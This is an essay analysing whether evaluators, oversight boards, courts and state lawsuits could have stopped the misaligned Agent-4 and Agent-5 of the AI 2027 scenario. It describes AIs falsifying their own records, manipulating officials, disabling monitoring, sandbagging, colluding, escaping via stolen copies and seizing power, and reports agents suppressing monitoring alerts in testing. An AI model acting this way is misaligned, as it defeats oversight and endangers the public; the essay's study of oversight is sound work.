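Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to do this, but thought that Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work and that the program fell short of Altman's promise. Other researchers also thought it fell short. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

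Von Arx also objected that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack. In AI 2027, Slack messages help Agent-5 manage the committee in one ending and help the safety team catch Agent-4 in the other. If OpenAI's AIs can read its Slack, they know more about the company than the people assessing them.

Apollo's publishing terms are more generous. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. But Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's explanation that it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. So if an engineer told Apollo that the company had ignored a warning, OpenAI could keep the details out of the report by declining to confirm them. Apollo can still tell readers when the company declines, and several refusals on one subject would be a warning sign.

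### A board that could say no

None of these evaluators can stop a model. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a body that could, if the US government took over the development of artificial general intelligence. The report takes no position on whether such a takeover would be wise. The project would have a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress, and it would need the board's approval for major steps such as training a new model or giving an AI more permissions.

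| Who | Access | Power to stop a release | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Briefings from senior managers | Can delay it, together with the full board | Reports to the board |
| OpenAI's management, shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | Its own staff's test results | Yes, and used it | Chose what to disclose |
| METR inside Anthropic | Close to that of the company's own risk team | None | Yes, with narrow redactions |
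| OpenAI's four assessors | Selected models, records and staff | None | Yes, subject to redactions and possible delays |
| Hastings-Woodhouse's proposed board | Regular and emergency reports from technical staff | Yes, and can also block training and new permissions | Proposal focuses on reports inside the project |

OpenBrain would have needed such a board's approval to train Agent-5, and again in November to give it more autonomy. Each time, OpenBrain would have had to make the case that the step was safe, whereas in AI 2027 those who are worried have to prove the danger. Technical staff could have triggered an emergency pause. Anyone with a safety concern could have raised it anonymously through a representative, and the process would have had to resolve the dispute rather than leave a memo unanswered.

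Experts can still be wrong, and they can still split 6–4. It would help to let any four of the ten members stop an AI. Under that rule, the four votes against Agent-4 in the race ending would have been enough. If stopping is right and each member independently has a 60% chance of seeing that, the committee stops the AI about 95% of the time. Even if the AI shapes the evidence and cuts that chance to 40%, the committee still stops it about 62% of the time. But the rule also causes many false alarms. When the AI is safe and each member has a 60% chance of seeing that, the committee stops it needlessly 62% of the time, and a President who fears losing to China would be unlikely to accept that.

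The board would also depend on the quality of the safety case, the written argument that an AI is safe enough for the next step. In the slowdown ending, researchers have to decide in April 2028 whether to trust a superintelligent AI called Safer-4. The safety case looks sound, but AIs wrote most of it and most of the tests. In the race ending, OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public after a safety case shows that it would always refuse malicious requests. That may well be true, but the safety case doesn't address the danger from Agent-5's own goals.

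## Could the courts have stopped it?

A court could have tested OpenBrain's safety case, because courts can order a company to hand over its records and make its staff answer an opposing lawyer's questions under oath. But a court can act only once someone brings a case, and nobody does in the race ending.

A lawsuit in late 2027 would have needed a plaintiff with standing to sue, a law that OpenBrain or the government had broken, evidence the plaintiff could use, and a losing side that would obey the ruling. People who feared Agent-4 would have had trouble meeting each of these requirements.

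### The lawsuit the committee feared

In the slowdown ending, the Oversight Committee gives both parties equal access to its AI before the 2028 election, partly because it fears how the courts would react if it didn't. A candidate whose opponent alone could use the AI, the world's best campaign adviser, would be an obvious plaintiff, and the lawsuit would be easy to win. In January 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Bost v. Illinois State Board of Elections* that candidates can challenge vote-counting rules without showing that the rules would cost them the election.

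The candidate could also cite federal law, which bans companies from contributing to candidates. Free advice from OpenBrain could count as a contribution. In *AI 2027*, every committee member can read the logs of all conversations with the AI, so any member could confirm that one side had been getting help. Courts also act quickly when an election is at stake. The Supreme Court settled the disputed 2000 presidential election 35 days after the vote.

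The committee therefore behaves better without a judge having to act. Agent-4's opponents can't make a comparable threat, because what they fear hasn't happened yet.

### Who can sue over a hidden risk?

Federal courts hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing, which requires a concrete injury of their own that the defendant caused and a court could remedy. A future injury can count, but the Supreme Court ruled in *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013) that it must be "certainly impending".

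The plaintiffs were lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who often talked to people abroad. They sued in 2008, on the day Congress gave the government new powers to collect foreigners' communications. The Court ruled 5–4 that they lacked standing because their fears rested on a chain of guesses. For the harm they feared to happen, the government would have to target their contacts, choose to use the new law to do it, get approval from the surveillance court, succeed in collecting the messages, and pick up the plaintiffs' words along the way. Some of them had taken expensive precautions, but the Court said they couldn't create standing by spending money to avoid a harm that might never come. It also said that the possibility that nobody else might be able to sue didn't give them standing.

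A lawsuit over Agent-4 would depend on a similar chain. Agent-4 would have to be misaligned and be building a successor to serve itself. OpenBrain's monitoring would have to miss this, people would have to give the successor a great deal of power, and the successor would have to use that power to hurt the plaintiff. If each step had a 70% chance given the steps before it, the whole chain would have about a 17% chance of happening. A 17% chance of being killed by an AI is frightening, but it is far short of "certainly impending", and standing depends much more on how likely an injury is than on how bad it would be.

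Breyer (2013) wrote for the four dissenting justices in *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* that certainty had never been the test, and that courts often act on harms that are only reasonably likely. He noted that the surveillance court approved 1,674 of the government's 1,676 applications in 2011, and that the government withdrew the other two. Later Supreme Court decisions have also accepted a "substantial risk" of injury, so a sympathetic judge might have let a case against OpenBrain go ahead.

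A leak can also give plaintiffs the proof they need to sue. A little over three months after the *Clapper* ruling, the press published an order from Edward Snowden's files that made Verizon hand over its customers' phone records. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) was a Verizon customer, so it now had proof that the government had collected its records. In May 2015 an appeals court agreed that the ACLU could sue and ruled that the program was illegal. The memo about Agent-4 couldn't help a plaintiff in the same way, because it described a danger to everyone without showing that any particular person had been injured.

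In March 2008 two men sued in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. The judge dismissed the case in September, 16 days after the collider sent its first beam around the ring. An appeals court later ruled that the plaintiff who appealed lacked standing because his fear of future harm was speculative. The result was sensible, since physicists had studied the danger and found none, and without some such rule anyone with a frightening theory could hold up an experiment. But the rule works well only if a judge can tell a frightening theory from a real warning, and OpenBrain's own researchers couldn't agree on whether the danger from their AI was real.

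A large group can sometimes sue over a risk that may be too small for one person to sue over. In 2006 an appeals court let the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, challenge a rule on a chemical that damages the ozone layer. The rule gave each person about a one in 200,000 chance of getting skin cancer. The group had around 490,000 members, so it could expect two or three to get it, and if the cases were independent there was a 91% chance of at least one. Adding members doesn't help with an AI takeover, which would hurt either everyone or no one. If one person faces a 17% risk, the chance that anyone in a group of half a million will be hurt is still only 17%.

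### Finding a broken law

A plaintiff who got past the standing rule would still have to say what OpenBrain had done wrong. No federal law forbids building a misaligned AI by accident, and a negligence claim usually requires that someone has already been hurt. No court would review the President's refusal to sign a treaty with China, because that is a foreign policy decision.

OpenBrain's false assurances about its new safety measures are a better target for a lawsuit. California's AI safety law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith, but a statement can break the state's older Unfair Competition Law just by being likely to deceive the public, even if the company believes it. OpenBrain leads the stock market's gains in 2026, so it evidently has shareholders, who might also sue on the grounds that it misled them about its most important product. But shareholders mostly want money,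 and their lawsuits take years. A judge who found that OpenBrain had misled people would also be more likely to order it to correct the statement than to switch off Agent-4.

### Keeping evidence out of court

OpenBrain works for the Defense Department, and much of the evidence about Agent-4 is secret. The government can use the state secrets privilege to keep such evidence out of a lawsuit. It can intervene to do this even when both sides are private parties.

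The leading case on the state secrets privilege began with a bomber that crashed in Georgia in 1948 while testing secret equipment. According to MTSU's *United States v. Zubaydah*, widows of civilians killed in the crash sued the government. The Air Force refused to give them its accident report, and in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) the Supreme Court sided with the Air Force without reading the report. The Court said the head of a department must claim the privilege personally, and a judge must then decide whether there is a reasonable danger of exposing military secrets. If there is, the plaintiff cannot have the evidence, however badly they need it. The report, made public decades later, described an engine fire and maintenance the Air Force had failed to carry out, and contained little about the secret equipment.

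In December 2027, any claim of the privilege over OpenBrain's records would have to come from the Defense Secretary. Cabinet officials are talking to Agent-5 by then, so Agent-5 could help decide whether a court sees the evidence against it.

The government can use the privilege even for facts that are already public. Abu Zubaydah, a prisoner at Guantánamo Bay, wanted two former CIA contractors to testify about his treatment at a secret prison in Poland. Newspapers had reported on the prison for years, and a European court had found that the CIA held him there. Even so, the U.S. Supreme Court (2022) ruled that the government could withhold information that would confirm or deny that the prison existed. Howe's *Fractured majority allows government to withhold information on torture* suggests the decision could make the privilege easier to use. By the same reasoning, the government could stop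 OpenBrain's staff from confirming the memo about Agent-4 in court even if the New York Times had printed it.

*The State Secrets Sidestep* explains that the state secrets privilege usually removes only particular evidence, while an older rule ends the whole lawsuit but applies to very few, mostly ones about secret government contracts. It argues that the executive branch has tried, with some success, to blur the distinction between them. OpenBrain's contract isn't secret in the older rule's sense, since the White House publicly announced the Oversight Committee. A plaintiff could go ahead with whatever unclassified evidence was left, though that might be only the memo.

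A judge could have helped a great deal without deciding whether Agent-4 was dangerous. Companies that expect a lawsuit have to preserve relevant evidence, and judges can order them to do it. A judge could have ordered OpenBrain to keep the frozen copies of Agent-4 that expose it in the slowdown ending, and to let independent experts question them in private. In May 2025, a judge in the New York Times's copyright lawsuit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted. But that order came 17 months after the newspaper sued, and Agent-4 would control the computers holding the evidence.

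### When judges defer to the military

Even with good evidence, a plaintiff who wanted OpenBrain to stop immediately would need a preliminary injunction, a court order that applies while the case continues. The plaintiff would have to show that they would probably win and suffer irreparable harm without the order. The judge would also weigh the harm to OpenBrain and to the public.

The Supreme Court used this test in 2008, when environmental groups sought to restrict the Navy's use of sonar near whales. Naval officers testified that the restrictions would leave crews badly prepared to find enemy submarines. The Navy also pointed out that it had trained in the area for 40 years without a documented sonar injury to a marine mammal. The Court deferred to the officers and lifted the restrictions the Navy was challenging. OpenBrain could make both arguments. Generals would testify that stopping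 Agent-4 would give China the lead, and the company would add that Agent-4 had never hurt anyone.

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows how much deference judges still give. Anthropic refused to let the military use its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk on March 3, 2026. Three days later, the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

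Anthropic challenged the decision, and on September 25 an appeals court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quoted the majority as saying the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it from doing national security work. The Pentagon could therefore act on a reasonable fear of what an AI might do, whereas a private plaintiff with the same kind of fear would have to show that harm was imminent. This deference would have helped the President in AI 2027 against OpenBrain if he had wanted to stop using Agent-4, but in the race ending he sides with OpenBrain.

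The ruling came 23 days after the deadline for removing Claude, so even a fairly quick case can finish too late to matter. But judges don't always side with the Pentagon. That summer, a federal judge in California ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing its views on AI, Huamani also reported. That case concerned a different rule and an action the Pentagon had already taken.

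### Fifty-five days in 1952

The best evidence that a court could have acted in time comes from the Korean War. In 1952 steelworkers were about to strike, and President Harry Truman feared that the army would run short of weapons. A few hours before the strike was due to begin, he ordered his Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills.

The companies obeyed under protest and sued. The Supreme Court's opinion in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) gives the dates:

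| Date in 1952 | Event | Days since the seizure |
|---|---|---|
| April 8 | Truman orders the seizure | 0 |
| April 30 | A trial judge forbids it, but an appeals court suspends his order the same day | 22 |
| May 3 | The Supreme Court takes the case | 25 |
| May 12 | Two days of argument begin | 34 |
| June 2 | The Supreme Court rules against Truman | 55 |

The vote was 6–3, according to Annenberg Classroom. The government had argued that even a brief strike would endanger the nation, and that a president had inherent power to prevent one. Justice Hugo Black replied that taking private property to keep production going was "a job for the Nation's lawmakers, not for its military authorities". Truman gave the mills back at once, and the workers then went on strike for 53 days.

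Fifty-five days from the middle of October 2027 is December 9, just before people in the scenario lose control, although OpenBrain would have been using Agent-5 for several weeks by then. In 1971 the Supreme Court moved even faster, letting newspapers go on printing the Pentagon Papers 15 days after the government first went to court to stop them. A lawsuit could therefore have been decided in time if it was as simple as these two.

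The steel case was simple because almost nobody disputed the facts. The President had published his order, and his Secretary of Commerce had told the companies' own presidents to run the mills for the government. The government admitted that no statute authorized the seizure, so the justices only had to decide whether the Constitution did. They didn't need to hear secret evidence or predict what would happen next.

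| What the court needs | Steel companies in 1952 | People endangered by Agent-4 in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| An injury | The government has already taken possession of their mills | None yet, and perhaps none until 2030 |
| A broken law | The government admits it has no statute behind it | No law against accidental misalignment |
| Evidence | A public order | Disputed test results, many of them secret |
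| A workable remedy | Give the mills back | Shut down an AI that runs the company's security |

It also helped that Truman had seized steel mills from powerful companies that wanted them back. In the race ending, the White House gets its seats on the Oversight Committee by expanding a contract with OpenBrain, which agrees to this and so has nothing to sue over.

### Why the rival companies don't sue

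In the slowdown ending, the President uses the Defense Production Act against five of OpenBrain's American rivals, in a seizure much like Truman's. Any of the five would have standing to sue and could easily prove that it had lost computing power.

They would have a good legal argument too. The Act existed in 1952, but Truman's lawyers called its procedure for seizing property "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. Congress let that part of the Act lapse the following year. The remaining parts let a president put military orders first and direct scarce materials to where the country needs them. They probably don't let a president shut down a company's main project.

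No court rules on the takeover in *AI 2027*, because the President negotiates with the companies' leaders first. They agree to support it in return for concessions, including a place in the project. They have the strongest grounds to sue of anyone in either ending, and they give up their lawsuit for a share of the power. The deal happens to improve oversight in this case, but a president could use similar concessions to prevent lawsuits over a takeover with a worse purpose.

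In the race ending, officials prepare a plan like this in August 2027 but never use it. OpenBrain's rivals lose business because its AI is better, and a company can't sue over that.

Dismissed employees could sue in either ending, since losing a salary is a clear injury. But judges rarely question a decision to refuse someone a clearance. Whistleblower laws generally protect people who have reported something, while OpenBrain fired these employees because they might report something. Many employment contracts would also send the dispute to a private arbitrator. Winning would only get the employees money or their old jobs back, though their lawyers might still have obtained some embarrassing documents.

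### California's lawsuit

State governments are in a much better position to sue. The standing rule in *Clapper* comes from the federal Constitution and doesn't bind state courts. California's attorney general can sue on behalf of the public without having suffered an injury, and OpenBrain's staff work in San Francisco.

On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face break-in. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of the company's poor security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). He wants a judge to declare the company's conduct a public nuisance, meaning something that interferes with rights the whole community shares, and to order the company to change (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). States have used public nuisance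 law against polluters and, more recently, against companies that sold opioids.

The lawsuit also accuses OpenAI of misleading people about safety. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported the claim that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If that is true, the state's investigation has already uncovered facts the public didn't have. Bonta's office subpoenaed the company on September 30, less than seven weeks before suing.

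OpenAI told Boone that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The company said it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the break-in. No judge has decided who is right.

The financial penalties could be tiny. California is seeking $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be $400,000. It would be far higher if the court counted each misled customer as a violation. The state is also seeking any profits from the violations. But a court order requiring OpenAI to change how it tests its models could matter more than the money.

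One of the complaints would have applied to Agent-4. Bonta cited OpenAI's report in October that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and turn off monitoring, a problem OpenBrain's safety team would have recognized. But California went to court after an actual attack on a company. In October 2027 Agent-4 hasn't attacked anyone, and a judge would need very strong evidence to call it a nuisance because of what it might do later.

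California sued 118 days after OpenAI admitted responsibility. At that pace, it would sue OpenBrain around February 10, 2028, and the case would only be starting. Bonta's office has now learned how to investigate an AI company, so it could probably move faster the second time.

OpenBrain could also delay a state lawsuit by trying to move it into federal court. Companies that work under the direction of federal officials can often do this, and OpenBrain could argue that it qualified because government officials were helping to run it through the Oversight Committee. The federal judge might eventually send the case back, but the dispute could use up the weeks that mattered. The committee, which the White House created to bring OpenBrain under control, may therefore have made the company harder for a state to sue.

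### Would a court order have worked?

In June 2025 the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. CASA* that federal judges probably can't block a government policy for the whole country just because one person has sued. An order should protect the people who brought the case, although class actions can still cover large groups.

This would matter less for Agent-4 than for Agent-5. The Court gave the example of someone who sues a neighbor for playing loud music at night. The judge can only help by making the neighbor turn it down, which benefits everyone else on the street too. Similarly, OpenBrain can't switch off Agent-4 for one plaintiff and keep it running for everyone else. The ruling would become an obstacle once Agent-5 was advising the whole government. Someone who objected to its role in their own tax case might get a human to review that case, but Agent-5 would continue working on all the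 others.

Judges also depend on other people to carry out their orders. The marshals who enforce federal rulings work for the Justice Department, which answers to the President. In March 2025 Judge James Boasberg told the government to turn around planes carrying Venezuelan migrants out of the country. The planes went on to El Salvador. The government denied disobeying him, and nine months later its appeals were still holding up his inquiry into whether officials were in contempt of court.

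OpenBrain would find it harder than the White House would to ignore a judge, since a court can fine a company more each day until it obeys. But fines only work if the company is able to obey. In December 2027, people could probably still have shut down Agent-5. By the middle of 2028, it controlled all of OpenBrain's computing power, and the company's employees could no longer have carried out a judge's order to shut it down.

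### Judges who use AI

*AI 2027* doesn't include judges among the people who can talk directly to Agent-5 in December 2027, but it says many others in government can choose from software and smaller AIs that Agent-5 designed. Judges would have many uses for these. Some judges already use AI. In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, asked ChatGPT what "landscaping" meant while working on a case about an in-ground trampoline. He described the experiment in his opinion and suggested that such tools might help judges work out the ordinary meaning of words.

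Other experiments with AI in the courts have gone worse. In July 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings that were full of mistakes. Neals's opinion contained quotations that didn't appear in the cases it cited. Wingate's order named plaintiffs who weren't part of the lawsuit. In letters that Senator Chuck Grassley published that October, Neals said an intern had used ChatGPT, and Wingate said a clerk had used Perplexity, another AI tool. Both said the drafts had gone out without the usual checks.

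Lawyers in the two cases noticed the mistakes within weeks because they could compare the rulings with public records. Biased advice from Agent-5 would be much harder to detect. Its citations would be correct, and it could help OpenBrain by making one side's argument a little clearer than the other's. A losing lawyer might suspect bias but would have no false quotation to show an appeals court.

The old rule against judges discussing a case in private with only one of the parties would help. It exists because the other side can't answer what it doesn't hear. A judge who asked Agent-5 to summarize a lawsuit about Agent-5 would be breaking this rule. The other side's lawyers could ask the judge to stop, or to leave the case to someone else, but they would first have to find out which software the judge was using and who had designed it.

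## Is it plausible that every check fails at once?

The race ending requires all of these checks to fail within a few months of each other. Suppose there are five checks, any one of which could stop Agent-5, and each has a 40% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.4^5, or about 1%. A forecast that depended on such a coincidence would be hard to take seriously.

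But the failures may share a common cause. Suppose a condition that weakens every check is present half the time. Each check fails 75% of the time when the condition is present and 5% of the time when it is absent. Each check still fails 40% of the time overall, so someone who studied only one would see no difference. However, all five now fail together about 12% of the time, nearly twelve times as often as they would if they failed independently.

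With the common cause, a failure in one check is also evidence that the others will fail. If Congress fails, there is a 94% chance that the cause is present, and the chance that the courts will fail too rises from 40% to 71%. If the checks were independent, a failure in Congress would not change the chance that the courts fail.

The common cause might affect only some of the checks. In the table, each unaffected check still has an independent 40% chance of failing.

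| Checks that the common cause reaches | Chance that all five fail |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| 2 of 5 | 2% |
| 3 of 5 | 3% |
| 4 of 5 | 6% |
| 5 of 5 | 12% |

These numbers are invented, and they are probably too optimistic for the race ending. The story takes place during a secretive race with China, so if the race is the common cause, it is present from the start, and the chance that all five checks fail is 24%. Two of the five, the press and allied governments, can only persuade others to stop Agent-5. That leaves the Oversight Committee, Congress and the courts, which all fail together 42% of the time when the cause is present.

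That many institutions would have to fail is a weak objection to the scenario. Whether anything could damage them all at once matters much more.

### How far the common causes reach

*AI 2027* contains four factors that could make every check fail at once: secrecy, speed, fear of China, and officials' reliance on one adviser. All four clearly affect the White House, the Oversight Committee and Congress, but they affect everyone else less evenly.

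| Possible common cause | Courts | State governments | Allied governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Strong, even after the leak | Strong until the leak | Strong until the leak |
| Speed | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Fear of China | Moderate, because judges defer to the military | Weak | Weak |
| Reliance on Agent-5 | Weak until 2028 | Weak until 2028 | Weak until 2028 |

Speed is the only factor that affects every check. A federal judge, a state attorney general and a European prime minister all have the same ten or eleven weeks to act, from the leak to the end of December. None of them normally settles anything important that quickly.

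Secrecy matters most before the October leak. In August the White House finally gives its closest intelligence allies some useful information and limited access to a few isolated copies of Agent-3, but it doesn't tell them what Agent-4 can do. After the leak, foreign leaders know enough to demand a pause, and they have little reason to worry that a pause would help China win, because China is demanding one too.

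Other countries lack power over OpenBrain. In August 2027, American companies have 70% of the world's AI computing power and China has 10%, which leaves 20% for everyone else. Taiwan still makes more than 80% of America's AI chips and could refuse to sell any more. But refusing would be a huge risk for a country that depends on American protection, and it wouldn't take away the chips Agent-4 already runs on.

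The scenario covers the last cause, reliance on Agent-5, in the most detail, but that reliance develops too late to explain much outside Washington. Governors, judges and foreign leaders can't talk to Agent-5 directly in December, and the public can't until 2028. If these outsiders fail in the autumn of 2027, they fail because they are slow or have no authority over OpenBrain. They might well have failed in the same way if Agent-5 had never tried to influence anyone.

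### Could an ordinary lobbyist do it?

In AI 2027, Agent-5 uses "ordinary corporate politics and ordinary lobbying", and is extremely good at both. AI 2027 allows that a superintelligent AI might be able to talk anyone into anything, but leaves such mind control out of the story because it is uncertain.

Agent-5 also starts from a strong position. Many important people already believe that OpenBrain's AI is trustworthy, and Agent-5 can produce arguments and evidence for this faster than anyone can answer them. Unlike a human lobbyist, it gives better advice than anyone else. Officials are also busy worrying about the opposition party, voters, jobs and China. AI 2027 concludes that the story would still make sense if Agent-5 had only the political skill of a typical corporate lobbyist.

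AI 2027 is fairly convincing about the checks it describes. The Oversight Committee has already decided to continue, and Congress needs far more votes to stop OpenBrain than to leave it alone. When the President turns down the treaty with China, he is listening to OpenBrain's human leaders. In each case, Agent-5 only has to keep people from changing course.

But a typical lobbyist has opponents, who are paid to tell the same officials the opposite. The claim in AI 2027 sets aside Agent-5's exceptional skill but keeps its other advantages: 400,000 copies, access to OpenBrain's internal messages, and hours of private conversation each day with nearly everyone who could object. Agent-5 probably gains more from its position than from its charm, since no human lobbyist has ever advised the committee chairs, the Defense Secretary and the generals all at once.

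The claim that every check fails is weaker for the checks the scenario leaves out. A lobbyist can't discuss a pending case privately with the judge. Winning over the states would take 50 separate campaigns, and an ambitious state attorney general could gain votes by suing a company that most people dislike. Any candidate in the 2028 presidential election could also campaign against Agent-5. A booming economy might leave that candidate with few supporters, but lobbying couldn't keep every such candidate off the ballot.

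In the scenario, government and media are totally captured by 2030, which no lobbyist has come close to achieving in a democracy. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) criticize writers on artificial general intelligence for often treating it as a magical solvent for human institutions. This criticism applies more to the scenario's later years than to its account of late 2027, which describes a vote, a treaty offer and a lobbying campaign in some detail.

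### A second AI to check the first

Relying on Agent-5 would be less dangerous if officials could get a second opinion from an AI that was nearly as good. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the scenario gives the leading AI godlike powers while everyone else's defenses stay roughly where they are. He thought this made no sense in a world that had cured cancer and even aging by 2029.

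Much of his response is about the final attack with biological weapons. He suggested that better air could cut the spread of a disease by a factor of 4, immediate detection of infections by a factor of 3, and a simple boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut it by a factor of 18, which he thought was enough to stop even measles. He didn't claim that people would win a war against such an AI, but a powerful AI has a lot to lose, and a good chance that its attack would partly fail might deter it.

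His conditions for success have more to do with institutions. Consensus-1 must not control every police force and army, be able to hack everyone's defenses at once, or dominate public information so completely that nobody prepares. These conditions would keep the world's defenses independent of one another.

He proposed protecting people from manipulation by giving them AIs that run on their own devices and are loyal to them. A Taiwanese app that checks messages for scams and rumors is an early example. He admitted that getting everyone to use such tools in time would be very difficult, but he thought it might be enough to equip the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the decisions, many of whom already consult several AIs.

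Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, replied that in the race ending nobody knows how to make an AI loyal to anyone. No rival company has a trustworthy AI only slightly weaker than OpenBrain's. DeepCent's AI may be competitive, but it is misaligned too, and American leaders would be right not to trust it. He also imagined the leading AIs spending 2028 absorbing, partnering with or crushing their competitors, although the scenario doesn't describe this.

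This is a good answer for 2028, but it depends on OpenBrain's lead. Officials in October 2027 could still consult older or weaker AIs, which don't have to be as capable as Agent-4 to notice that two of its explanations contradict each other. In the slowdown ending, the safety team uses weaker AIs this way.

Kokotajlo also conceded that it is dangerous to rely on building one dominant AI and hoping it is aligned. He expected real events to be messier than the scenario, and said the team had been under pressure to keep it simple and short. He was talking about the final attack, but the same pressure may be why no judge appears.

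Tom Davidson, an AI researcher who joined the discussion, suggested a way to catch an AI that was holding back. OpenBrain's staff could ask it for the 50 most promising ways to defend humanity and ask human experts for their own 50. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had missed, the staff should be suspicious.

Kokotajlo doubted that this would settle anything. He pointed out that OpenAI isn't carrying out the reforms outside experts would recommend to stop it from becoming too powerful, yet people don't agree that this proves bad intentions. Another participant, Lukas Finnveden, replied that OpenAI probably would respond if the government and most of society pressed it hard. Kokotajlo agreed, but expected OpenBrain's leaders to trust their AI and only a few junior employees to be suspicious. So Davidson's test might well produce useful evidence, but someone with authority would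 have to want that evidence.

### What changes when there are several rivals

Kokotajlo also wrote, in reply to Buterin, that he would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the lead while AI research was accelerating. At least one of them would also need an aligned AI, which he thought was unlikely because making one would probably set a company back by more than three months.

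Both of these conditions hold in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, which the AI Futures Project published in January 2026. OpenBrain's two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, start 2027 only a month behind it. Elaris has been more careful than the others, and its AI, Elara-3, is aligned.

Institutions do much better in this story. In the spring, a NeuroMorph model removes a safety check from hospital software to make it faster, and four patients die. Congress then requires AI companies to give the Department of Energy their most advanced models for national security tests, and provides $1.5 billion for research on understanding and controlling AI. When the memo about Agent-4 leaks in October, the President orders Agent-4 and Elara-3 to examine each other under the department's supervision.

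The results are ambiguous. Agent-4 has altered its own records, and it draws attention to everything suspicious Elara-3 has done. But the experts conclude that Agent-4 is more likely than not to be misaligned, and the White House decides this is enough to shut it down, whereas OpenBrain's leaders in *AI 2027* had wanted proof.

The shutdown comes too late to contain Agent-4, which has already let Chinese hackers steal a copy. Agent-4 later spreads copies of itself online and offers its help to dozens of governments. More than a dozen countries accept, including Russia, India and Brazil. After threats of nuclear war, the three strongest AIs agree to divide outer space. Humanity survives and keeps Earth, but gets only a quarter of outer space.

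Allied governments also gain some power in this story. To keep them from turning to Agent-4, the United States gives its closest allies limited votes on its Oversight Committee, for decisions such as whether to seek a decisive military advantage. The allies have this leverage only because another AI is available, so they could never have won these votes from a single dominant company.

The rival companies are only one of several changes that could explain this outcome. The scenario also assumes that alignment is slightly easier and the US government somewhat more competent. The hospital deaths give Congress a visible disaster months before the leak, and without them legislators would have had much less reason to act early. Still, the variant shows one plausible way for several checks to work together, which neither ending of *AI 2027* does.

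Having more AIs would help less if they were all misaligned, because they could join forces. Finnveden thought this was likely. Davidson asked why a misaligned AI wouldn't betray the others to people instead. He argued that people can use the law to make their promises credible, while an AI plotting to break the law makes a poor partner. Finnveden answered that even if people could prevent a takeover by offering AIs a large share of future resources, they probably wouldn't make the offer. He also thought people would eventually be unable to tell which AI was telling the truth. The department's scientists already have that problem with Agent-4 and Elara-3.

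### Would officials hand over so much power?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people can stop a very capable AI from becoming powerful. They accept that AI will keep getting more capable, but they think it gains power only if people give it access and authority, and that there are many ways to limit both.

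They borrow several of these from other fields, including cybersecurity's practice of giving each user only the access their job requires, engineering's circuit breakers that stop a machine when it crosses a safety limit, and software design's practice of making important actions reversible. They don't expect much from having a person approve every decision, because that person tends to become a rubber stamp, which is roughly what has happened to officials in *AI 2027* by mid-2028.

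Limiting Agent-5's access would have made a big difference in November 2027. OpenBrain gives this one AI more autonomy over work ranging from power plants to military research. Separate systems with no shared memory could have done much of that work, and none of them would have known everything. But the committee would have lost some of Agent-5's speed in a race it thought it was winning by a few months.

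Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own interests. They think existing tests show little about this, because participants lose almost nothing by agreeing with the AI. In one study, the most they could lose was a £20 bonus, which would go to charity.

Even if they are right about persuasion, the race ending is no less plausible, because Agent-5 doesn't have to talk people out of protecting themselves if they see no threat. An official who uses Agent-5 gets better advice, finishes more work and sees politics become friendlier. As far as anyone can tell, keeping it is in that official's interest, and the harm stays hidden until 2030.

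Narayanan and Kapoor take a more hopeful view of races between companies than the one in AI 2027. They point out that the meatpacking, steamboat and aviation industries all cut corners on safety until regulators held companies accountable for it. More recently, the self-driving car company Cruise fell far behind its more careful rival Waymo, partly because Cruise lost its license. OpenBrain doesn't need a license to use Agent-4 inside the company, so regulators have none to revoke. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay also explicitly leaves out military AI, while much of Agent-5's power comes from the military.

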